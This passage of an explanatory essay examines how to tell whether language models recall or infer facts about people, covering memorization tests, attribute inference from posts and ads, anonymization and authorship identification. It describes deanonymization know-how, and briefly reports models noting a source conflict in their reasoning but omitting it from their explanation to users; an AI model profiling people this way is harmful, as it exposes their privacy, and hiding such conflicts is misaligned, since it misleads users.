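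The distinction matters for someone like Alda because a developer could truthfully say that users will almost never see her number, even though the model's weights still contain information about it. A tester who asks the model for the number only a few times can't tell whether the weights contain that information.

### Completing text that was not in the training data

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* challenges the usual inference that a model was trained on any text it can reproduce. Its retraining experiments showed that a model can still complete a passage after the researchers delete every exact copy from the training data. In a second set of experiments, the researchers tried to cause this deliberately, using texts published too recently for the tested models to have trained on, such as a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles and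 a Google blog post about a quantum chip. They created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each text, for example by replacing many of its tokens with random ones or switching letters between upper and lower case.

After fine-tuning on damaged copies of a text, models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters could often complete the original, even though no copy shared a long run of tokens with it. Larger models generally did better, but even the smallest could do this when half the tokens in every copy were random. Models fine-tuned on short overlapping pieces of the text did much worse. Because models can learn a text from damaged copies, a developer that searches its training data only for exact matches may miss the source of what its model produces.

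Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-copy of a training text should count as part of the training data. On that definition, the surviving completions in the retraining experiments are ordinary memorization, and the deleted passages never counted as unseen text. The disagreement is smaller than this suggests, because the retraining experiments had already revealed such near-copies and no case of "creative generalization". When Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment, many of the passages their model had memorized were software licenses and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions.

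The reply is convincing for personal data. If a model completes a sentence from Alda's profile because it trained on a badly scanned copy, it is still recalling information about her. The retraining experiments weaken the case for relying on text searches more than the case for treating extraction as evidence of memory. They also show that matched controls are harder to find, since a tester has to rule out near-copies as well as exact ones, usually without access to the training data.

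### Ranking a true fact against false ones

Most facts about people don't come as passages to complete. Staufer tests whether a model ranks the true value of a fact above 100 false values taken from other people. For Alda's occupation, the test would compare "Alda Ketilsdóttir's occupation is physiotherapist" with versions that say "nurse", "carpenter" or "philosopher". It scores each version with the formula applied earlier to Alda's home town, so an occupation doesn't rank first merely because it is common. If the true value ranks first, Staufer counts the fact as memorized.

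The similar names in that formula are scrambled versions of the real one, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". They keep some of its spelling but may not suggest the same nationality or gender to a model, so the correction might not fully remove the effect of guessing from the name. Other real Icelandic names would be a better comparison for Alda.

Staufer applied the method to 200 people with entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Half were well known and half were not, judged by Wikipedia coverage. The questions covered occupation, language, birthplace, citizenship, and sex or gender, each in 11 phrasings. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the true value ranked first in 38.8% of cases for the well-known people and 22.4% for the others. The 70-billion-parameter version scored lower on the lesser-known people, at 18.7%, although larger models tended to favor the true value by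 a wider margin when it ranked first.

These rates measure how consistently a model picks the true value across phrasings. If one success in 11 phrasings is enough, the smaller Llama model's rate for well-known people rises above 80% for every type of fact. This looser rule makes sense for someone worried about exposure, because a user needs only one phrasing that works. But it also counts more lucky guesses. If all 101 values were equally likely and the phrasings independent, a model with no information about the person would succeed at least once about 10% of the time, compared with 1% for a single phrasing.

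In practice the values are not equally likely. Someone's name may suggest their language and citizenship, and some false values may rank lower only because they fit the sentence badly. Staufer also had no comparison group of people known to be absent from the training data, so we can't tell how much of the 22.4% is recall and how much is guessing. Adding other true facts about the person to the prompt lowered the rates, whereas fuller prompts helped the Hubble models recover planted facts. Staufer suggests the extra information made more answers plausible.

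Combining the two methods would deal with some of these problems, since a conformal test can use any score. Suppose Alda came from Ísafjörður, a small town in the northwest, and the model gave that answer a probability of 0.20 for her but only 0.01 for women with similar names. Ranked by raw probability, she would fall below the many controls from Reykjavík, because the model gives their home town a probability of about 0.40. Staufer's score, with α set to 1, compares the model's probability for each woman with its probability for women with similar names. Alda would score ln(0.20 / 0.01), or about 3.0, while a typical control from Reykjavík would score close to zero. If none of the 99 controls reached 3.0, p would be 0.01.

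### Why a birth year is harder than a paragraph

Extraction studies usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Almost no single fact about a person is that long. When Cooper and colleagues shortened the Wikipedia continuations to one token, OLMo 2 predicted it correctly for 65% of the training passages and 58% of the unseen ones, so a correct answer of that length is, on its own, almost no evidence of memory.

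A birth year is about as short as a personal fact can be. If Alda played in a senior handball league in 2019, perhaps 20 birth years are plausible, and a random guess among them would be right 5% of the time. Picking one of 20 years takes about 4.3 bits of information, compared with about 21.5 bits for an Icelandic mobile number. A prompt that mentions when she finished school also narrows her birth year to within a year or two, but the overlap measure might miss this clue because the two years may have few digits in common.

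The model's confidence can help, but only in comparison with controls. Suppose it gives Alda's true birth year a probability of 0.95. If it is just as confident about a random year for players it has never seen, it will be right by luck for about one in 20 of them. About five of the 99 controls will then match her score, and p will be about 0.06. If it spreads its probability over many years for unknown players, none of the controls will score nearly as high and p will be 0.01, so the same answer with the same confidence is much better evidence of memory.

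Finding controls is also harder for short facts. Cooper and colleagues could not clean their controls when the continuations were only one or two tokens long, because almost any continuation that short appears somewhere in older text. The number 1990 is in every large training set, so a control requires that no training document connects a particular woman with that year, not even indirectly by giving her age at a tournament.

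A tester can sometimes ask for more detail. Asking for Alda's full date of birth instead of just the year raises the number of possible answers from 20 to about 7,300, and the day and month are much harder to work out from her career than the year. Adding her graduation year would help far less, because a model that had guessed her birth year could guess that too.

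## Inference about people the model cannot have seen

The tests so far check for signs that training stored a fact about someone. To measure inference, a tester can choose people whom the training data can't have covered: people the tester invented, people who first appear in records after the knowledge cutoff, or people known only from unpublished material. If the model answers correctly about these people, it isn't recalling them. For people the model does know, the tester has to change the text instead.

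The model could still be guessing, so the experiment needs a second comparison, with only the person's name in the prompt. For example, suppose 100 Icelanders unknown to the model each lend the tester a private letter. With the letter in the prompt, the model names the right home town for 70 of them. With only the name, it answers "Reykjavík" every time and is right for 36. The letters account for the 34-point difference, and the other 36 points come from guessing the most populous town. Some of the best-known studies report only the accuracy with the text in the prompt, which is 70% in this example.

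### Personal details from Reddit comments

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight personal details, including age, income, location and relationship status. The researchers had read the comments and recorded every detail they could work out, which took about 112 hours. GPT-4's first guess matched their answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses did 95.2% of the time. In an example modeled on the real comments, a user complains about waiting at an intersection for a hook turn, and GPT-4 infers that the user lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

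About a quarter of the labels were at the lowest of five difficulty levels, where users more or less state the fact, for instance by mentioning their master's degree. At the highest level, GPT-4 was still right 69% of the time, but that level had fewer than 25 labels.

The comments date from 2012 to early 2016 and come from a public archive, so they could easily have been in the models' training data. To check for memorization, Staab and colleagues took the 720 comments of at least 100 tokens, gave the models the beginning of each, and compared the output with the comment's actual last 50 tokens. The close matches were mostly website addresses, plus a few items such as well-known jokes and a paragraph of law, all of which probably exist in many places online. The researchers could not run this check on the Claude models.

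The check makes word-for-word recall unlikely, but it covers only an eighth of the comments, and a model can learn a fact without being able to recite the text it came from. GPT-4 might have learned from other posts that a user lives in Melbourne. But to use that knowledge, it would have to recognize the user from a handful of comments, which seems much harder than knowing where people make hook turns.

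The study also doesn't report how often GPT-4 would have been right about these users without their comments, which is a bigger gap. This baseline matters most for details with few possible answers. GPT-4 was right about sex 97.8% of the time, but if 70% of the users were men, always answering "male" would score 70%. The same paper has a cleaner test on tweets by equal numbers of men and women. Guessing would be right half the time on that test, and GPT-4 was right 90.2% of the time. Location needs a baseline less, because no single place is common enough to explain GPT-4's 86%. When the researchers used a commercial tool to blank out names, places, ages and numbers in the comments, accuracy on location fell to about 55%, so many of the clues were in ordinary wording that such tools don't remove.

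### Invented Reddit users

Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) invented the users in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* so that models could not remember them from training data. GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles, each with a writing style and the same eight kinds of personal detail. Language models then wrote 7,823 comments as these people in 103 discussion threads, with instructions to reflect the profile but never state a detail outright. When 40 volunteers tried to tell the comments from real ones, they were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

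GPT-4 scored 76% on this collection, called SynthPAI, and got 80% of locations right. Accuracy across the 18 tested models was about 10 points lower than on the real comments, partly because real users sometimes state their age or income, but the models ranked in much the same order. The models can't have recalled these 300 people, who did not exist before the study, and the similar results suggest that recall contributed little to the scores for real users.

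But facts about invented people can be too easy to infer. GPT-4 wrote the profiles, proposed most of the labels and was then one of the models tested. If it associates a certain way of writing with nurses from Texas, a comment written to fit such a profile may contain the same stereotype that GPT-4 later uses to identify the nurse. Claude 3 Opus, from a different company, did almost as well, so the clues are not specific to GPT-4. However, models trained on similar text may share stereotypes.

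The choice of labels also raises the score. Yukhymenko and colleagues kept a label only if it could be worked out from the comments and matched the profile, which left 1,110 of the 2,400 details in the 300 profiles. If GPT-4 had been wrong about all the others, its score across all 2,400 would be about 35% instead of 76%. The same applies to the real users, for whom the researchers had about two usable labels each out of a possible eight. Both headline figures measure how often a model finds a detail that a careful reader could also find, not how much it can find out about a random stranger.

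SynthPAI is harder than real life in other respects. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that its users write fewer and much shorter posts than real Reddit users. A score of 76% could therefore overestimate or underestimate accuracy on real people's unpublished writing. GPT-4 is also several generations old. In both studies larger models generally did better, and Yukhymenko and colleagues also saw gains from newer versions, so the assistants of 2026 probably infer more from the same comments.

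### The advertisements a person sees

Private records of real people avoid the problems of invented records. Tests of author identification use unpublished peer reviews for this reason. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026) used the ads that 891 Australian Facebook users saw between 2021 and 2023. These volunteers had installed a browser plugin that saved each ad and had answered a questionnaire about themselves. A model may have seen some of the ads in training, but it is very unlikely to have seen a list of which ads a particular person saw. The volunteers supplied the correct answers, so the researchers did not have to limit the test to details that a reader could work out.

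Gemini 2.0 Flash first described each ad in words, then summarized what the ads in each browsing session suggested about the user, and finally combined each user's summaries into one profile. Chen and colleagues compared the results with a baseline that always gives the most common answer in Australia, according to the census or, for political party, an election study. The last column below shows the score for always giving the most common answer among the volunteers, calculated from the study's figures on who took part.

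| Detail | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Most common answer in Australia | Most common answer among the volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (7 brackets) | 41.2% | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| Gender | 74.9% | 36.5% | 63.5% |
| Education | 44.9% | 21.8% | 42.0% |
| Employment | 62.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Party | 39.9% | 3.1% | 37.1% |
| Income (12 brackets) | 9.1% | 9.3% | 16.5% |

The volunteers were not typical Australians. Most were men, and only 3% preferred the Liberal–National coalition, the party the national baseline assigns to everyone. A model that always answered "Labor" would have beaten that baseline by 34 points without seeing any ads. The national figures are a reasonable baseline for what a snoop gains over guessing, since a snoop wouldn't know who had volunteered. But the last column is a better test of whether the ads revealed anything about the individual. By that standard, the ads helped a lot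 with age and somewhat with gender, but added only about three points for education and party. For income, Gemini did worse than a fixed answer.

Accuracy understates the political signal in the ads. Gemini scored 23.9% on macro F1, which gives each of the five party options equal weight, while always answering "Labor" would score about 11%. So the ads contained some information about party preference, but not enough to be confident about any one person.

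Chen and colleagues also tested newer models on 100 single browsing sessions and had six people try the same task. The people were right about gender 73.7% of the time, GPT-5 76% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75%, but with only 100 sessions these differences are too small to mean much. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a clearer lead over the people on education (51% to 34%) and employment (53% to 38%). The people and the models didn't work from quite the same material, because the people looked at the ad images while the models read descriptions.

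A human baseline shows how hard a task is, but it doesn't separate inference from guessing, since people guess too. On party preference, GPT-5 scored 25%, the same as the human average. The researchers had picked the sessions to match the volunteers' make-up, so always answering "Labor" should have scored about 37%.

A further control would give the model no ads and ask for its best guess about an Australian Facebook user. The study's "random control" only shuffles the order of the ads or sessions, so it can't show what the model would have guessed without seeing any ads.

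### Voters who registered after the cutoff

A name contains much less information about a person than two years of ads, so experiments with names show how accurate guesses based only on population patterns can be. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* reports how well models predict the race that American voters gave when they registered, using only their full name and county. The researcher picked 10,000 Florida voters, a quarter each White, Black, Hispanic and Asian, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Gemini 3.0 Flash was right 83.8% of the time. The standard statistical method, which combines census tables of surnames with the racial make-up of the area, reached 78.0% when it also used first and middle names.

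Equal-sized groups matter because some models favor the majority. In a balanced sample, GPT-5.4 mini, set to reason at length, labeled 91% of voters White and was right only 33% of the time. In an ordinary sample where most voters are White, the same tendency would have looked like high accuracy.

The training data may have included some of these voters along with their race, since North Carolina's voter file is free to download. To check for recall, the researcher compared the model's accuracy on 400 people in that state who first registered in 2025, which he or she treated as after the model's cutoff, and 400 who had registered by 2010. Gemini 3.0 Flash was right for 81.8% of the new voters and 84.5% of the old ones. With groups this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 points in favor of the new voters to 8 points in favor of the old. The result shows that the model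 doesn't depend mainly on remembering voters, but recall could still contribute a little.

A newly registered voter may also appear in older records. A 45-year-old who moved to North Carolina in 2025 could have been on another state's rolls for decades, and even an 18-year-old may appear in a school sports report or a grandparent's obituary. Such pages seldom mention anyone's race, so this probably matters little for the voter study, but it would matter more in a test of home towns. A handball player who joins Alda's league next year may have been in the published line-ups of her home town's youth team since she was ten. A careful tester would search for earlier mentions of each person and choose people who first appeared after the model's release, because training data can run past the published cutoff.

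The researcher also tested invented names, made by shuffling first and middle names among the surnames within each racial group. None of the resulting full names appeared in the voter files. Gemini 3.0 Flash was slightly more accurate on these than on the real names, with 84.5% against 82.0% in North Carolina and 84.2% against 83.2% in Florida. If it had relied on memories of individual voters, its accuracy should have dropped.

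Shuffling may make the task easier, though, which could hide a small drop. Suppose a fifth of the people in a group have neither a first name nor a surname typical of it, while everyone else has both. The model will probably misclassify that fifth. After shuffling, most of their surnames are paired with a typical first name, and only 4% of the invented people (a fifth of a fifth) have no typical name. Real names aren't divided this neatly, but any tendency for untypical names to go together would have a similar effect. The shuffled names may also belong to real people elsewhere.

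Another check is to test the model on records that are not readily available online. Alabama charges about $37,000 for its voter file, South Carolina restricts access, and neither state has posted its file publicly. In both, Gemini 3.0 Flash beat the surname-and-area method by at least 10 points. When that method also used first and middle names, Gemini was still ahead in South Carolina but slightly behind in Alabama. In Lebanon, whose voter file is also not readily available online, Gemini chose among seven religious sects and was right for 66.5% of voters. It was right for 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters, who have distinctive names, but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other sects. Guessing from names would produce this gap, and there would be no obvious reason for it if the model had memorized the voter file.

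Newer models are not reliably better at this task. Among 35 models tested on four states with little or no reasoning, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best overall, scoring 75.0 to 81.2% depending on the state. But GPT-6 Luna did worse than the much older GPT-4o in all four. A name reveals only so much about a person, so better models have more room to improve when they guess from a long letter or years of comments.

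### Recalling famous people with the same name

A model's guess about a stranger can depend on its recall of other people. In *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, GPT-4.1-mini receives a name and lists real people with the same or a similar name. One prompt asks for up to four politicians, scientists and other public figures, and another for up to four athletes and entertainers. The most common nationality on the combined list becomes the prediction. If the model lists no one, which happened for 17 to 18% of names, it predicts the nationality directly.

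When asked about Alda, the model might list Icelandic singers and politicians whose names end in "-dóttir" and infer that she is Icelandic. Deleting her records from the training data would not change this answer, but deleting those of the singers and politicians might.

The method was right 81.7% of the time across 99 nationalities. No nationality had more than 800 of the roughly 75,000 names, so always giving the same answer would score about 1%. The same model without the listing step is a more useful baseline. In that comparison, accuracy was 81.4% with the step and 75.0% without it. The study attributes some of the errors to famous people of the wrong nationality who share the name. For example, the model identified Guillermo Cerda, who is Mexican, as Chilean, and Riad Hammadou, who is Algerian, as French.

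However, the model may have read about the people in this test. The names come from a dataset that Park, in *Nationality Prediction from Name*, describes building from the titles of biographies in the June 2020 English Wikipedia. Everyone in the test therefore had a Wikipedia article, and the prompt asks for people with exactly that name. When the model correctly labels Natalie Cook as Australian, it may be remembering the Natalie Cook who has the article. Even the 75.0% without the listing step may include some recall.

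A tester could check this with shuffled names like those in the voter study. The tester would combine first names and surnames from the same nationality, discard any combination that belongs to a known person, and run both versions of the method again. If listing famous people still added about six points, the gain would have to come from memory of namesakes, because there would be no article about the person to remember.

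## Changing the text about a person the model knows

Choosing people whom the training data can't have covered is no help when the question is about someone famous. In that case the tester can leave the model alone and change the text. Suppose a magazine profile of Sólrún Brandsdóttir, an invented Icelandic singer whom the model knows well, describes her soundchecks and her tour bus but never says what she does for a living. The model gives her occupation as "singer". It may have recalled this from her name or inferred it from the tour bus, and four changes to the profile would help to tell which:

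| Change to the profile | If the model recalls her occupation from her name | If it infers her occupation from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Replace her name with "[PERSON]" | "Singer" loses its support | Still "singer" |
| Replace her name with a similar one the model doesn't know | "Singer" loses its support | Still "singer" |
| Keep her name but describe her as a plumber | Still "singer" | "Plumber" |
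| Keep her name but remove everything about her work | Still "singer" | "The text doesn't say" |

Swapping the name for another Icelandic woman's name is a cleaner test of recall than hiding it, because hiding it also removes clues to her nationality and sex. After a swap, the model could still make the same guesses from those clues, but it would no longer have the name it needs to recall facts about her.

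### Reading a two-by-two table

Suppose the tester picks 100 famous Icelanders and writes two short notes for each, one with clues to the person's real occupation and one about adopting a dog. The model reads each note once with the famous name and once with a similar unknown name, and has to choose from ten occupations. These are the shares of answers that match the famous person's real occupation:

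| | Silent note | Informative note |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown name | 20% | 70% |
| Famous name | 60% | 85% |

The 20% accuracy comes from guessing, perhaps because a fifth of the group are musicians and the model always picks "musician". Adding clues to the notes about unknown names raises accuracy by 50 points through inference, while putting a famous name on notes without clues raises it by 40 points through recall.

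When the note is informative, the famous name adds only 15 points. The interaction is the difference between the name's two effects, 15 − 40 = −25 points. However, the famous name halves the wrong answers with both kinds of note, from 80% to 40% and from 30% to 15%. We would expect this if recall worked equally often in both cases and the clues left fewer mistakes to correct, so the negative interaction doesn't show that the model mostly stops recalling once the text has clues. If the famous name had scored 70% with the informative note, the same as the unknown name, that would suggest that the model didn't use its stored knowledge when it had clues. A score well above 85% would suggest that the name and the clues make each other more useful. For example, a mention of an album may only help if the model can recall whose album it is.

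The results also depend on whether the model may answer "cannot determine". If it may, the share for famous names whose notes omit the occupation measures how often the model gives a stored fact that the text doesn't support. A model that follows instructions could score zero even if it has stored all 100 occupations.

### Famous names in silent texts

Wang and Song ran an experiment of this kind in October 2026 on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. They used 995 of the most viewed people on English Wikipedia and matched each person with up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one with a small spelling change, and an unrelated invented name that fitted the person's region and gender. Each model received 121,594 different prompts. In a separate check, the models recognized 93 to 99% of the famous people.

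The main task was to label a person's occupation, country, age bracket and gender from a short text alone. Some texts were about a famous person but contradicted the facts, for instance by describing them as a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. No model gave the person's real details instead, even when the text only hinted at the false ones.

When the text gave no clue to a person's occupation, age or country, Claude and Gemini always answered "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's real occupation in 17% of cases, real age bracket in 14.9% and real country in 6.8%. For example, after reading that "Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden", it gave her occupation as entertainment. It never gave the matching labels for the invented names, which rules out guessing from the kind of name. Sharing only a first name or surname with a celebrity also had no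 effect.

Long-lasting fame mattered more than the total number of page views. The effect on occupation was 30.7 points for people who attracted steady attention all year and 7.3 points for those whose page views came mostly from a single month.

All three models often inferred gender from the first name, for invented people as well as famous ones, so Wang and Song left gender out of their main measure of recall.

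The wording of the task also changed how often GPT-5.6 Luna used its stored knowledge. Promising a bonus for specific labels in the prompt raised the effect on occupation from 17.0 to 29.3 points, and threatening to remove annotators with low accuracy raised it to 25.7 points. Researchers might add such a threat to get more careful labels, but asking for accuracy could also lead a model to supply recalled labels, because these are nearly always true of the celebrity.

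In another part of the study, the models rated job applicants' suitability for leadership from 1 to 10, based on notes that mentioned only hobbies. A famous name raised the average rating by 0.28 points for Gemini and 0.22 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Wang and Song had set aside 70% of the celebrities to confirm their first results, and only Gemini's increase held up in that group after correction for multiple tests. Gemini had never labeled anyone with a remembered occupation, so a tester who looked only at the labels would have missed the effect of famous names on its ratings.

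Two safeguards reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's unsupported labels for occupation, age and country to zero. One was a sentence that warned the model that the person might share a name with a public figure and told it to label only information in the text. The other replaced the name with "[PERSON]". The warning made the model too cautious about gender, and its accuracy on texts that indicated the person's gender fell from 85.9% to 77.7%. Replacing the name raised that accuracy to 100%. Wang and Song also suggest labeling each text with and without the name and checking the cases where the labels differ, which doubles the number of queries.

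The perfect record on false profiles is less impressive than it looks, because a plumber in Winnipeg called Sheryl Crow is probably not the singer. Even a model that knows the singer well has good reason to follow the text. A stricter test would make the person's identity certain and change one fact, for example by naming Sólrún's best-known albums but saying she grew up in the wrong town.

### When the text contradicts what the model has stored

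In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that the smaller models of the time often kept to facts from training even when the passage they were given contradicted those facts. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, note that this was most common when the conflicting names were familiar, and that later studies found that models followed the text if it was coherent and convincing.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) suggests that no model has a fixed preference between its stored facts and the text in its prompt. The study gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Across six kinds of fact, the models gave the stored answer 24% of the time on average, and larger models did so more often. But rephrasing the question changed that rate by up to 95 percentage points in the same model. When a passage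 of about 120 tokens elaborated on the false claim, every model became more likely to follow the text.

Some of the smallest models seemed to follow the text only because they had never learned the fact. Several could not name the author of any book in the test, even without a conflict. A tester therefore has to check that a model has learned a fact before interpreting a failure to use it.

Luo, Rath and colleagues made this check for five recent models in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026). They kept only questions on health, economics and psychology that every model usually answered correctly without help, then added an encyclopaedia-style article supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models mostly switched to the wrong answer, although GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 did so less often than the others. Across these questions and two older test sets, only about a third of the responses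 mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open models often identified the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation they gave the user.

Telling a model which source to use doesn't fully stop it from using the other. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to rely only on a passage, and its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its beliefs with an implausible claim than when the passage agreed with them. One such claim was that a dance party had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. When they told the model to ignore the passage and rely only on its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its beliefs, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one.

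These results seem inconsistent with the absence of errors on Wang and Song's false profiles. The most likely explanation is that a model can read a false profile as describing another person with the same name, but there is only one Phobos, so it can't avoid the conflict that way. The models and tasks also differed.

### Familiar names can make a text easier to follow

A famous name can help a model even when it doesn't recall the answer. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, numbers and dates in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles with invented ones, keeping sums and timelines consistent, and asked nine models the same questions about both versions. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, accuracy was 6.5 to 8.1 points lower for the invented versions. Some of the 15 points that famous names added to informative notes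 in the two-by-two table could also come from the notes being easier for the model to read.

Only 1.0 to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers to these reasoning questions about the invented versions matched the original article. The researchers conclude that models rarely skip the reasoning and recall an answer. But an article with all its names and dates replaced contains little that could trigger recall of the original. Recall is more likely with the real articles, where this measure can't detect it because the recalled answer is also the correct one.

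Partly altered articles are more informative because they keep some real names. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose toward half, then partly recovered when all the details were invented. Stored facts about the remaining real names may have interfered with the altered details.

### What hiding names costs

Economists have a similar problem when they test whether a model can predict a company's future from an old document, because the model may remember what happened next. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) made an early attempt to prevent this by replacing company names in news headlines with "Blahblahblah". Predictions for the period covered by the training data improved, apparently because the model's general associations with a company had interfered with its assessment of the headline. Hiding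 a name can therefore improve an answer as well as worsen it, so the change in accuracy doesn't by itself measure recall.

Instructions to forget are even less reliable. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%. It was right 98.0% of the time for quarters after 2010, but only 40% for quarters after its real knowledge cutoff. A date can trigger recall much as a name can. In *Fake Date Tests* (2026), models given the economic statistics available in November 2008 made lower forecasts when the prompt stated the true date than when it stated a false one.

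Hiding names works better than instructions but removes useful information. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. The layoffs are bad news at a struggling retailer but may be a sign of discipline at a profitable technology company. A reader who sees only "FIRM_1" and "NUMBER_1" can't tell which.

In a test of how much anonymizing text weakens a model's predictions, GPT-4o-mini read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and estimated the risk of a credit downgrade within a year. The calls took place after the model's knowledge cutoff, so it could not have remembered the outcomes. When the model read the original transcripts, an increase of one standard deviation in its risk score went with a 6.1-point higher chance of a downgrade. For two kinds of anonymized transcript, the figures were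 4.7 and 4.9 points. More than half of this loss arose because the model judged the same passage differently once the names and numbers were gone. The scores predicted downgrades no better for calls from before the cutoff, so there was little sign that the model remembered those outcomes.

A tester who compares famous names only with "[PERSON]" would count such losses as recall. For example, if hiding the names in the informative notes lowers accuracy to 64%, famous names score 21 points higher than hidden ones. But unknown names also score 6 points higher than hidden ones because they still carry ordinary hints, so only the remaining 15 points depend on the name being famous.

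### Recognizing a person without the name

The most serious weakness of hiding a name is that the model may work out who the person is from the other details and then recall the rest. If Sólrún's profile still says that she sang at Eurovision in a dress made of fish skin, the model could probably identify her without her name. Wang and Song's success with "[PERSON]" doesn't rule this out, because their silent texts had no such identifying details, only ones like long walks and a vegetable garden, which would fit millions of people.

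Wu and colleagues used standard software to replace names, numbers and places in company transcripts, but GPT-4o-mini could still name 66.88% of the companies. They then tried a stricter procedure, in which a language model hides details, rewrites the text, checks whether it can still identify the company, and repeats the process if it can. This lowered the figure to 9.04%.

The procedure's developers are more optimistic that it hides identities and preserves meaning. According to a seminar abstract on the website of the Universidad de Chile, models identified the companies in more than 500,000 treated news articles no better than chance, and judgments of whether the news was good or bad matched those from the original text more than 90% of the time. But when Lopez-Lira and colleagues applied the same approach to a call by the furniture company Ethan Allen, GPT-4o still identified the company,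 the quarter and the year. It also recognized every anonymized call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Calls are much longer than most news articles and contain more clues, which may explain the difference.

Whether a model recognizes a person depends heavily on how famous they are. In *Anonymity at Risk?*, Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus (2023) hid the names in 10,000 Wikipedia biographies and gave models short excerpts. GPT-4 guessed at least part of the right name in 71% of cases, although by that standard "Max Orwell" would count for George Orwell. In 7,673 anonymized Swiss court rulings, the models identified only one person. When the researchers supplied relevant news articles for seven other rulings, GPT-4 identified five of the people.

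Web search can have the same effect as those news articles. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes using a model with web search to try to identify scientists from anonymized interviews. Of the 24 interviews that mentioned a publication, the model matched six to the exact work. Those scientists could be identified by searching for details from their interviews, rather than by recall.

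A tester can check the anonymization by asking the model who the person is. A correct name shows that the anonymization failed, but a wrong name or a refusal doesn't show that the model isn't using what it remembers. GPT-4 declined to guess names in the court rulings that Nyffenegger and colleagues showed it, which may reflect its privacy training more than its knowledge. Lopez-Lira and colleagues add that a model may use stored knowledge about an anonymized company's industry or period without identifying the company. The tester can remove more details, but this also removes evidence the model could use for inference. If the person wrote the text, their writing style may still identify them.

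## Naming the author of an unsigned text

Suppose Alda has blogged about sports injuries under her own name for ten years and then posts an unsigned complaint about a clinic. Someone pastes the complaint into an assistant, which correctly names her as the author. The model can't have memorized the complaint, because it is new. General knowledge wouldn't supply her name either, since thousands of people could have written it. The model must have recalled something about Alda in particular, such as her favorite subjects or turns of phrase, and inferred from the match that she wrote the complaint. It would have no basis for its answer if either the blog had been missing from the training data or the complaint from the prompt.

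### Older ways of identifying authors

Researchers have long identified authors by measurable habits of writing, a method called stylometry. In 1964, the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace used counts of common words to work out who wrote the disputed *Federalist* essays on the US constitution. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists typical measures, including average sentence length, the number of punctuation marks and the share of words that occur only once. A tester calculates these for the unsigned text and for known samples from each possible author, then looks for the closest match.

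A model can make the same comparison if the samples are in its context, without having stored anything about the writers. Without samples, the models in two 2026 studies did badly. Zhang and Zhang had an agent built on GPT-4.1 list possible authors for 1,000 news articles, using web search and whatever the model knew. A list of 20 names included the real author for only 1.2% of the articles, compared with 78.1% when the agent could draw on a prepared database of authors and their articles, which also narrowed the field. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026) reports that open models were ineffective when the prompt gave only labels for the authors and did better when it included writing samples or descriptions of each author's style.

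### Kelsey Piper's test

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper tested a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, on her own unpublished drafts and described the results in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument. Claude named her as the most likely author of 125 words about a political comedy series, while ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different commentator. Claude also identified her as the author of a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. ChatGPT identified her from the review and the essay.

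The chat product might have given the model Piper's identity. She had no memory enabled and used incognito mode, but those settings alone don't rule this out. However, a friend got the same result on his own computer, and so did Piper through the API, the interface that programs use to query a model directly. One reader who repeated the test at first got other names, most of them writers listed in the reader's saved preferences. After deleting the list, the reader kept getting Piper's name. Coding tools carry a similar risk. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) points out that Claude Code puts the user's email address in the model's context.

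Topic clues could explain some of the results. Piper acknowledges that the 125 words were clearly the start of a political column, which narrows down the possible authors. She has also published articles about education, the subject of the school report. The film review and the novel were further from her published work. Piper thought the reasons the models gave were often nonsense, so they don't establish which clues mattered.

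Another reader suggested that Claude had learned to answer with Piper's name when asked who wrote a text. Piper often asks models this question, and few other people do, so a model might learn that her name is a good answer if its training data included accounts of these tests. One of her other tests fits this idea. Claude could not identify a friend of hers who had published little, but from the friend's messages in a private chat group it guessed two other members, one of whom was Piper. Piper attributes these guesses to friends picking up each other's style.

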